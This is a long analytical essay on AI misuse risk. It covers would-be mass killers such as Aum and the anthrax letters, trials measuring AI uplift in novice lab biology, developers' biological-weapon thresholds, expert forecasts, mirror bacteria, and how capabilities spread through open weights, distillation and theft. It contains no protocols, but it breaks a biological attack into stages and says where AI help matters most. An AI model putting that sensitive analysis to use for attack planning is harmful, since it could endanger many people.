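The sender of the 2001 anthrax letters had the skill that Aum lacked. The letters went to news organizations and members of the US Congress, and five people died. The FBI blamed Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors had charged him. A National Research Council review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, Ivins had the training and access to do something worse. But the letters look more like an attempt to frighten people than to kill as many as possible, since some told the recipient to take penicillin. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, so the attack could not grow into an epidemic.

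Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", was a former mathematics professor whose homemade bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. He wanted to overthrow "the economic and technological basis of the present society". Torres thinks Kaczynski would probably have pressed a button to end industrial civilization, though he was not trying to make humanity extinct. Kaczynski was clever and patient enough to evade the FBI for nearly twenty years, but his weapons could kill only a few people at a time, and his doctorate in mathematics had not taught him microbiology.

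All three cases involved highly trained people, so training does not rule out murderous intentions. But none combined a wish to kill vast numbers of people with the ability to make a contagious weapon. Aum and Kaczynski wanted much more destruction than they could cause, while the sender of the letters could probably have caused more than he did. This fits Amodei's account, but three famous cases are too few to establish a correlation.

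### Who might want to end humanity

Torres points out that an agent who deliberately caused human extinction would have to want everyone else dead and not care about surviving. Most terrorists don't meet these conditions, since they want to change the world and need people left alive in it. A shorter essay, *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016), gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could not have gained Northern Ireland by killing everyone who lived there.

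Torres's main classification has five categories of agent that might cause an existential catastrophe on purpose:

- superintelligent machines, which are outside the subject of misuse except where people direct them;
- idiosyncratic actors with private grievances, such as school shooters;
- ecoterrorists who think the rest of nature would be better off without humans, or without civilization;
- religious terrorists, especially those who believe they must destroy the world to save it;
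- rogue states, which would be more likely to impose a permanent tyranny than to cause extinction.

Torres considers the idiosyncratic actors especially worrying because there may be more of them than of any other type. The shorter essay adds negative utilitarians, who believe that morality aims to minimize suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart observed in 1958 that this view seems to imply that we should kill everyone painlessly. As far as anyone knows, no violent group has ever declared it as its programme.

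A later revision, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023), sorts people by whether they want the death of much of humanity, the end of civilization, a global war, or extinction. This is more useful for judging danger because some of these goals are much harder to achieve than others. Kaczynski wanted to end civilization. Aum wanted a global war that would lead to near-extinction, with its own members as survivors. Torres found no notable group that had set out to kill everyone, including itself.

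In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), security researchers Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman think it is almost certain that, among eight billion people, at least a handful want to exterminate humanity because of delusions, despair or personal beliefs. But one person acting alone would find this much harder than a group would, and a group's members need a shared ideology. Few ideologies call for the end of the world. The candidates are the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can follow, extreme environmentalism, and a strong form of negative utilitarianism.

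At least one group besides Aum held such an ideology. RISE, formed in Chicago in the 1970s, wanted to destroy humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few environmentally conscious revolutionaries, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*. The article calls such motives "by no means common among terrorists".

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ways such people might succeed. A direct attack would require extraordinary capability, and engineered organisms are the only existing weapons suited to it that terrorists might plausibly make and use themselves. Sabotaging a protective measure, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid, would take much less skill but would matter only if an asteroid was already on its way. A smaller attack might also do indirect harm, for example by provoking governments into a reckless response.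 Kallenborn and Ackerman judge terrorism extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term.

That judgement is reasonable for the terrorists of 2023. It is less secure as a forecast, because it assumes that individuals who want to cause such harm lack the abilities of a group. If an AI model can supply the expertise of several colleagues, someone with a private delusion no longer has to recruit anyone who shares it. Kallenborn and Ackerman themselves say that AI may lower the barriers considerably.

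There seems to be no reliable estimate of how many people have such motives. *Who shapes global risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Torres's test of asking who would press a button that instantly killed all humans. It would be hard to get an honest answer from anyone who would press it. Attempts are easier to count. Bleek knows of only two non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon, one by Aum and one by the sender of the anthrax letters. Both fall between 1970 and 2010, a rate of one every twenty years. That rate leaves out people who would have liked to try but saw no way to do so.

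### Would violent people choose a slow and indiscriminate weapon?

Amodei says the best objection to his own argument, which he has rarely seen raised, is that a biological attack may not appeal to the people who commit massacres. Such an attack is reasonably likely to infect the attacker, doesn't fit the military fantasies that many violent people have, and is hard to aim at particular people. It might also take months, even with an AI model's guidance, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience.

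The Norwegian terrorist Anders Behring Breivik advocated the use of biological weapons, including anthrax, in his manifesto, but Bleek reports no evidence that he ever obtained the bacterium or the means to use it. In 2011 he killed 77 people with a bomb and guns. He may have preferred those weapons or been unable to make biological ones, and these explanations lead to opposite conclusions about whether he would have used biological weapons if he had had expert help.

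Amodei calls such reluctance "very flimsy protection", since a disturbed loner's motives can change unpredictably. Ideological terrorists are often willing to spend a great deal of time and effort, as the September 11 hijackers did. Advances in biology may also make it possible to aim a disease at people of a particular ancestry, which would attract murderers who now have no use for an indiscriminate weapon. He adds that even a very rare motive is dangerous because it has to arise only once.

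He also notes that murder seems to follow fashions. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common afterwards. No new technology explains the change, and violent people appear to have copied one another. This supports the objection for now, because biological attack is not in fashion. But a single notorious success could change that, and several attempts might then follow in quick succession.

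Amodei's reply is convincing about committed groups. Aum pursued its weapons for about five years and kept going after repeated failures, even when its own members were exposed. The reply is weaker about loners, because the fact that their motives could change isn't evidence that they will. The "only once" argument doesn't settle the matter either, because a sufficiently rare motive might not arise for centuries. But if AI agents do more of the work themselves, a plan that now takes months of concentration might require much less patience.

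### An illustrative calculation

Multiplying assumed values for these unknowns shows how much depends on them. Suppose a billion people use AI capable of guiding an attack, and one in ten million of them, or 100 people, becomes willing to commit one in a given year. If one in a thousand of those willing people attempts an attack, there would be an attempt every ten years on average, twice the rate in Bleek's record. If one attempt in ten succeeds, there would be one successful attack a century on average, and about a 39% chance of at least one within fifty years.

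All of these numbers are guesses rather than estimates. Because they are multiplied together, a tenfold change in any of them changes the answer tenfold. The factor that matters most is therefore the one whose true value could be furthest from the guess. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time, with deliberately wide ranges for the factors with the least evidence.

| Factor | Value used | Range tried | Successful attacks a year |
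|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 billion | 500 million to 5 billion | 0.005 to 0.05 |
| Willing each year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 to 1 |
| Persist to an attempt | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 | 0.0001 to 1 |
| Attempts that succeed | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 2 | 0.001 to 0.05 |

Companies can count users, and experiments can give some evidence of how often attempts succeed. The estimates of willingness and persistence are the least certain, and both may be wrong in the same direction. The resulting rate ranges from one successful attack in a million years, if both are at the bottom of their ranges, to a hundred a year if both are at the top. People would soon notice if the highest values were true. But ten years without a successful attack, with capable AI in wide use, would rule out with reasonable confidence only rates above about 0.3 a year, and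 would give almost no evidence about whether the rate was 0.01 or far lower.

Willingness and persistence are also not independent. Suppose 99 of the 100 willing people are disturbed loners, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of persisting, and the other is a committed ideologue with a one-in-ten chance. The average is still about one in a thousand, but the ideologue accounts for 91% of the expected attempts. Even if the objection about patience held for every loner, it would remove less than a tenth of the expected attempts. Amodei's scenario, in which AI gives a loner the skills of a virologist, would then matter less than one in which AI helps a small, determined group avoid Aum's mistakes.

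A successful attack would not necessarily end civilization either. If one in a thousand did, the hazard in this example would be one in 100,000 a year. The one-in-a-thousand figure is as uncertain as any in the table.

### Individuals or states?

Organized conflict has killed far more people than lone attackers. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, a statistical analysis of conflicts from 1400 to 2000, puts average deaths at 0.09% of the world's population a year, or about seven million people a year at today's population. If one private attack a century killed ten million people, the average would be 100,000 a year. To match the average for conflict, each such attack would have to kill more than 700 million.

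The conflict figures are rough. They include a correction for missing records, which assumes that only about 4% of deaths in 1400 appear in the data. Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, described his own guesses about the missing share as little better than wild. Without the correction, the worst years are those of the two world wars instead of the Thirty Years' War.

The same analysis fits curves to the deadliest years and extends them to estimate the chance that a conflict kills everyone. Some curves give about 5% a year, which is absurd, since humanity would then have had almost no chance of surviving the six centuries in the data. Curves fitted only to the very worst years give a negligible risk, and the analysis favors those. But in nearly all of those years, armies had no weapon that could have killed billions of people, so extending the curves is a poor way to estimate the risk from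 a war fought with nuclear or engineered biological weapons.

States do have such weapons. ÓhÉigeartaigh counts about 12,500 nuclear warheads, nearly 90% of them American or Russian. He cites an estimate that a war between those two countries could kill more than five billion people, mainly through famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. Another team, however, predicts much less smoke. He thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Leading states have also run large biological weapons programmes, with far more money and expertise than Aum had.

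Vinge ranked nuclear war between states as the most likely existential threat, and in his interview with Reason he complained that fear of nuclear terrorism had distracted people from it. He thought it very plausible that the world would return to mutually assured destruction, in which each side deters the other by threatening to annihilate it. In his 2007 talk, he observed that planning for such a war employs very clever people and enormous resources to make greater and greater destruction possible. Motive and ability are not negatively correlated in this case, because governments recruit and pay the experts.

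In discussing destruction, Amodei concentrates on small actors because even weak ones can do great damage where attack is much easier than defence, and there are far more of them. States are also easier to deter, since they have territory and populations to lose. Torres notes that a rational North Korean leadership would avoid an all-out nuclear war that ruined its own agriculture. To seize power, however, an actor has to overcome everyone else, so the strongest actors are the ones to fear. Amodei says people should probably worry substantially more about this kind of misuse than about destruction.

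Deterrence has not removed the danger, though, and the history of killing does not support the idea that individuals are the main threat today. The reason to watch them is that the ability to cause a catastrophe may spread from a few governments to a large part of the public. Small groups might also use the power that states already have. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it conceivable that terrorists could trick one nuclear-armed state into attacking another, especially during a crisis. Smaller arsenals would therefore reduce the harm that either states or terrorists could do.

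## Has AI made biological weapons easier to build?

Biology seems to be the field where the power to kill on a vast scale is most likely to pass from governments to individuals. It has the features that worried Joy: an organism can multiply after its release, the materials are cheap compared with those for a nuclear weapon, and governments cannot simply forbid the knowledge because it also produces medicines and vaccines. Amodei wrote in his essay that biology worried him more than any other area of misuse.

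AI models are trained on an enormous amount of scientific writing and can explain it to anyone who asks. Whether this makes a biological weapon easier to build depends on what stopped people from building one before.

### The stages of an attack

An attacker has to decide to use a biological weapon, learn what to do, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the agent so that it spreads. AI could affect every stage, but some more than others.

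| Stage | What AI could change |
|---|---|
| Intent | Little directly, though a plan that looks feasible may tempt people who would otherwise have dismissed the idea |
| Knowledge | A great deal, by finding, explaining and combining published science |
| Materials | Some planning and choice of supplies, but suppliers still have to sell them |
| Laboratory work | Advice and help with mistakes, but a person or an automated laboratory still has to do the work |
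| Release | Some planning, though an attacker has little chance to test a plan |

Failure at any stage ends the attempt, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose an amateur who has already decided to attack has a 50% chance of acquiring the knowledge, a 50% chance of getting the materials, a 2% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 20% chance of releasing the result effectively. These invented numbers give a 0.1% chance of success overall. An AI model that supplied all the missing knowledge would double that chance, while one that raised the chance of laboratory success from 2% to 20% would increase it tenfold. AI therefore increases the danger most if it helps at the stage where attackers are most likely to fail.

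### What held back earlier weapons programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that people trying to build these weapons usually failed at the practical work. She interviewed scientists from the former Soviet and American weapons programmes and compared these programmes with smaller efforts, including those of Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo. In her account, a lack of money, materials or scientific information seldom held a programme back. Success depended on tacit knowledge and on an organization in which people with different skills worked together for years.

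Her most striking evidence comes from the Soviet Union. A new plant in Kazakhstan took years to produce a weapon that scientists elsewhere in the country had already developed, even though it had written instructions and experienced staff from the earlier site. Living organisms respond to small changes in their surroundings, so staff had to redevelop procedures that had worked at the earlier site. Secrecy made this harder by keeping scientists from consulting colleagues who had already solved the same problem.

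If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, a model trained on text lacks much of the knowledge an attacker needs, because nobody wrote it down. But AI could weaken the organizational barrier by replacing some of the specialists. A model that can examine a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong also does part of a mentor's job.

Her cases may overstate how hard it is for today's attackers to build a biological weapon. States wanted weapons that they could produce in bulk, store for long periods and deliver by military means. Someone relying on contagion might need none of that, and commercial kits and services now do some work that once took long practice. But an attacker has to work in secret, without the staff or facilities that states had, so we cannot tell from history alone how much tacit knowledge still protects us.

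### A trial in a real laboratory

Researchers have begun to measure uplift, or how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

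The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The tasks imitated the general process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. Participants received objectives but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

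The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). This small difference could easily be due to chance.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gap that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the tasks. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because they designed this analysis afterwards, it is weaker evidence than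 the comparison they had planned.

Small gains at successive stages can multiply. Someone 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each of four independent stages would be nearly four times as likely to complete them all. But Hong and colleagues' model showed no such build-up. Its estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.3 times, which was also compatible with no effect.

The participants' conversations with the models help explain the modest results. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits Ouagrham-Gormley's view that people learn much laboratory skill by watching and doing. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who used AI became less convinced that it had helped them, while those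 without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

More than half the group without AI learned to grow cells, which goes against her view. Experts had expected this to be difficult without a teacher because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. Some tacit knowledge may be easier to learn without a mentor than people who had one think.

The success rate of about 6% doesn't measure an amateur's chance of building a weapon. Participants had an equipped laboratory and didn't have to combine the tasks into a complete project. But they also couldn't study at home or ask another person for help, and they had only eight weeks, whereas a committed attacker might have more time and patience.

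### Why other tests show larger effects

AI models do far better on question-answering tests. METR (2026) reports that o3, an OpenAI model from early 2025, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. o3 was among the models available to the novices in the laboratory trial. A model can therefore answer such questions better than most specialists while the people using it still fail at laboratory work.

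AI also greatly improves novices' performance when they only have to answer questions or write code. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy was actually about three and a half times as high. On one coding task, the average score was 0.167 without AI and 0.778 with it. The exception was a set of long written answers on virology, where the AI group scored 0.534 and the other group 0.582.

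Trials with trained biologists have mostly tested written protocols. Anthropic ran two such trials for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. Biologists with doctorates scored an average of 0.64 with the model, compared with 0.37 with the internet alone, but even the best plans were not fully workable. Amodei similarly wrote in his essay that, by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements of earlier models suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

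These findings don't contradict one another. *From Protocol to Pipette*, a March 2026 commentary, discusses both the laboratory trial and the computer-based one. Their results differ largely because describing a procedure correctly is only part of carrying it out. Experience matters too, because a novice may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas an expert can discard bad suggestions and use good ones. Results with novices may therefore be a poor guide to how much AI helps a disaffected scientist.

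Chance explains some of the rest. If AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12%. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting that effect. Tripling the odds would raise the success rate to about 17.5%, which they had a 73% chance of detecting. Their result is therefore much stronger evidence against a very large effect on hands-on work than against a moderate one. Amodei's doubling falls within the range they estimated for a typical task, and his tripling falls just outside it. However, he was referring to several areas and not necessarily to laboratory work.

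Models have also become far more capable since the trial began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available to participants only on the 28th day. The result therefore doesn't show what an amateur could do with a model from late 2026, particularly one connected to automated equipment.

One of the trial's researchers makes this point in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (randomized controlled trial). The researcher recommends repeating such trials about every six months and designing new ones for experts, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether the trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. The researcher says the main obstacle to running more trials is a shortage of skilled staff, not cost.

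### What developers have concluded about their own models

AI companies must decide whether to release a model without perfect evidence. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Acting on that basis requires much less evidence than showing that a model does help, but it is sensible when a mistake might kill many people.

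Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic defined them as follows:

- **CB-1:** the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.
- **CB-2:** the model could do the work of the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

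Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated it as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that, in Anthropic's view, ruled out CB-2. Anthropic released it with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to other recent models.

Anthropic has been less confident about CB-2. When it released Mythos 5 in June, it said the decision that the model fell below this threshold was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can therefore be dangerous when experts use it and still fall below the threshold, because it is easier to speed up an expert's work than to replace the expert.

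Anthropic then updated its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the new threshold covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise and excludes other ways it might enable a novel weapon. The change makes judgements from before and after August harder to compare.

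In November the company decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Teams of experts used the model on demanding projects, including one involving viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. In the virus project, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also made errors in identifying which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

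Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold, but he doubts the method. Each model scores somewhat better than the last, the company judges that the increase is not enough to cross the threshold, and outsiders don't know what score would cross it. At some point a model, or a person who has found a way around its weaknesses, may produce a sudden jump in ability, and he is not convinced that these tests would reveal it in advance. His objection is serious, because a test of gradual improvement gives little warning of an abrupt change, and a team with 16 hours may not find what a determined group could achieve in a year.

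Anthropic also conducts most of this testing itself. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the Mythos 5.1 decision, noted that the decision depended on labour-intensive evaluations. Such tests are slow and expensive to repeat, and outsiders can rarely check them. Anthropic has an incentive to release its models, but also reason to fear the consequences of releasing one too early.

Some evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond experiments. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. This does not establish that they intended to make a weapon or came close to doing so. But they were scientists, unlike the participants in the best public trial, who had barely worked in a laboratory.

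### How much might AI raise the risk of an epidemic?

Turning test scores into a yearly risk requires further assumptions about how many people would try, how often they would succeed and how far a disease would spread. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports no consensus on how best to do this. Engineers can estimate the risk of a nuclear accident by listing the ways a reactor's parts might fail, but AI models have so many uses that nobody can make a comparable list. The available figures are therefore mostly informed people's judgements.

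The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments.

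The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that o3 had matched a team of top virologists by April 2025, though most participants had expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The experts estimated a risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus, falling to 0.4% if developers protected their models against misuse and the law required companies to screen DNA orders.

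Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters in connection with the laboratory trial, after o3 had met the condition. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader definition that also counted outbreaks causing a trillion dollars of damage. The two groups were different, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the later forecasters do not seem to have concluded from o3's test performance that the danger had risen fivefold, as the earlier experts had predicted, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the yearly risk is now 1.5%.

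Before seeing the trial's results, the median forecaster expected 12% of people without AI and 27% of people with it to complete the core tasks. Virologists expected 30% and 40%, while superforecasters were much closer to the actual results, at 8% and 16%. The people who knew the laboratory work best made the worst predictions of how novices would do, although the groups were small.

Among the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey, learning the results lowered the median estimate of the risk in 2028 only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median estimate was 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. They did not expect such a result soon. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Forecasters had already underestimated how fast AI would improve on written tests, so these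 predictions may be too low as well.

The estimates also include accidents, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory, so they overstate the risk from misuse alone. The GovAI report on bioterrorism covers only lone attackers. It assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a fairly complex virus by 10 percentage points, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic on average. GovAI's online summary gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which shows how much such estimates depend on their inputs.

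If the yearly risk stayed at 0.2%, the chance of at least one human-caused epidemic in twenty years would be about 4%, and at 1.5% it would be about 26%. But an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, or even several million, would fall far short of ending civilization, and none of these surveys provides an estimate for P in Sotos's model.

### Mirror life

A possible worst case is a mirror bacterium, which doesn't yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known life builds proteins from left-handed molecules and DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Immune systems and natural predators depend on recognizing molecules of the usual form, so they might fail to stop it.

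In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists, some of whom had worked towards making mirror cells, warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in many plant and animal species, including humans, and spread through the environment. They recommended that nobody create such bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe. They thought the ability to make them was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances.

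Much about the danger remains uncertain because nobody has made a mirror bacterium or tested whether one could find food and compete outside a laboratory. Amateurs today could not make one, whichever AI model they used. The more plausible danger is that AI greatly shortens the research for a well-funded laboratory, after which others would have far less to discover.

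## How fast do dangerous capabilities spread once they exist?

In Sotos's model, the danger grows with the number of people able to end civilization. If AI can give people that ability, the number depends on how quickly dangerous capabilities spread from the most advanced companies to everyone else. They can spread much faster by some routes than by others.

### How a capability gets out

Training a model to a fixed standard becomes cheaper as chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a program that correctly labels 93% of the pictures in a standard test. Training such a program cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Computation per dollar on AI chips was doubling about every two years, while better algorithms were halving the computation needed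 every nine months. Together, those trends halve the cost about every six and a half months, which would reduce it 160-fold in four years, close to the actual 200-fold fall.

Running a trained model gets cheaper too. In early 2023 OpenAI charged $120 for a million tokens (words or parts of words) of output from GPT-4. GPT-4.1, which performs comparably on many tests, later cost about a fifteenth as much (Puri 2026, *Small models, big threats*). Puri also analysed more than 5,000 downloadable models and found that the size needed to reach a given test score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Smaller models need less memory, so they run on cheaper machines. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned some of the models to the tests, which would inflate their scores.

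People who can't afford to train a model can download an open-weight one, meaning a model whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that such a release has "no undo button". A developer that keeps its model closed can watch for misuse, improve its filters, ban users or withdraw the model, but it loses those options once other people have copies of the weights. A downloaded model may still refuse harmful requests, but users can often train it to stop refusing.

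Developers can also copy a stronger model's abilities by training a new model on its outputs, a technique called distillation. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairmen of two committees of the US House of Representatives alleged that some Chinese companies had done this to American models without permission. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the chairmen cited federal investigations that found developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the outputs. Distillation requires access to a model's outputs, so outsiders can't use it to copy a model that its developer keeps entirely private.

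Theft can spread a dangerous capability immediately, possibly before the developer has told anybody that it exists. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who might break into a company and steal its model weights.

Knowledge of how to build such models usually spreads most slowly. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Methods still spread when employees change companies or somebody else has the same idea. *How powerful AIs get cheap* gives an example from cryptography, where researchers at MIT in the late 1970s rediscovered and published algorithms that the American and British governments had developed in secret a few years before.

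If dangerous capabilities spread only through falling training costs, most people would wait years to get them. If the cost halves every six and a half months, someone with $1 million could train the equivalent of a $100 million model after about three and a half years, and someone with $10,000 could do so after about seven. That halving rate comes from image recognition and may not hold for language models. But open-weight models have been catching up with the leading models within months, so how soon everyone else gets a capability depends mainly on a few well-funded companies that give their models away.

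### Why the leaders get there first

Pilz and colleagues argue that more efficient training has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the companies that spend most reach new levels first. They imagine a capability that no one can afford at first. As training becomes more efficient, the largest investor can afford to train a model that has it, then a medium-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then the largest investor has moved on to something more powerful.

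Figures from Epoch AI fit this account. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0 on its index, which combines many tests of capability. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 148.2 with about a tenth of GPT-5's estimated training computation. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, though. Better algorithms also may not explain the whole difference if Moonshot learned from other companies' models.

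Defenders get a head start because dangerous capabilities tend to appear first at a few known companies. Those companies can test for them, warn governments and use their best models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The leading companies have also widened their advantage by spending more. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

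Pilz and colleagues also describe limits to this head start. Performance sometimes reaches a ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leaders have little room to improve and others catch up. In other fields, attack may be easier than defence, and even an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a worse one.

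Not all dangerous capabilities require enormous computing power. An early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-3. A small laboratory could be the first to build a specialized tool of that kind. Developers may also overlook a capability in their own model until the public is already using the model, and by then they have lost their head start.

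### How far behind are open-weight models?

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag rises to six months if the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's. A similar method gave an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

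In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used few networks. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on an index of hacking ability. The tests differ, so this doesn't mean the gap had widened.

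Four months is probably too short an estimate of how far open models lag in general ability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones, possibly because developers tune open models to the public tests. Epoch AI raises the same concern and adds that leading companies do not always release their strongest models, so the true lag may be longer than any public comparison can show.

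Open models can also be much less capable than closed ones while trailing them by only a few months. In June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 equalled a closed model only 3.4 months older, but GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index where the best closed model scored 60. That April, AISI had recorded some of the largest jumps in AI hacking ability in its tests, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It cautioned that the lag it had measured could not predict when open models would make the same jump.

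The think tank CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese AI by what it can do, and not only by how far behind it is. This is also the better way to judge the risk of misuse. If last year's best model could help someone kill thousands of people, and that person has downloaded a version of it, it matters little that this year's best model is far ahead.

Prices fall just as unevenly. AISI compared the cost per task within two pairs of models, using tasks that both models in a pair could reliably complete. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later, cost $0.28. In the other pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The price therefore fell by a factor of about 45 in the first pair and about 2.5 in the second. These are advertised prices, which depend on companies' profit margins as well as their costs, and V4-Pro did much worse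 than Opus 4.5 in the longer simulated attacks.

### One capability's journey to a home computer

Epoch AI's data let readers trace one level of ability from a closed service to a model small enough for a home computer. Anthropic's flagship model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 144.7 in August 2025, a level OpenAI's o3 had already passed that April.

| Date | Model | Score | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits each |
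|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 (closed) | 147.3 | Not public | Not applicable |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B (open weights) | 145.8 | 235 billion | About 118 GB |
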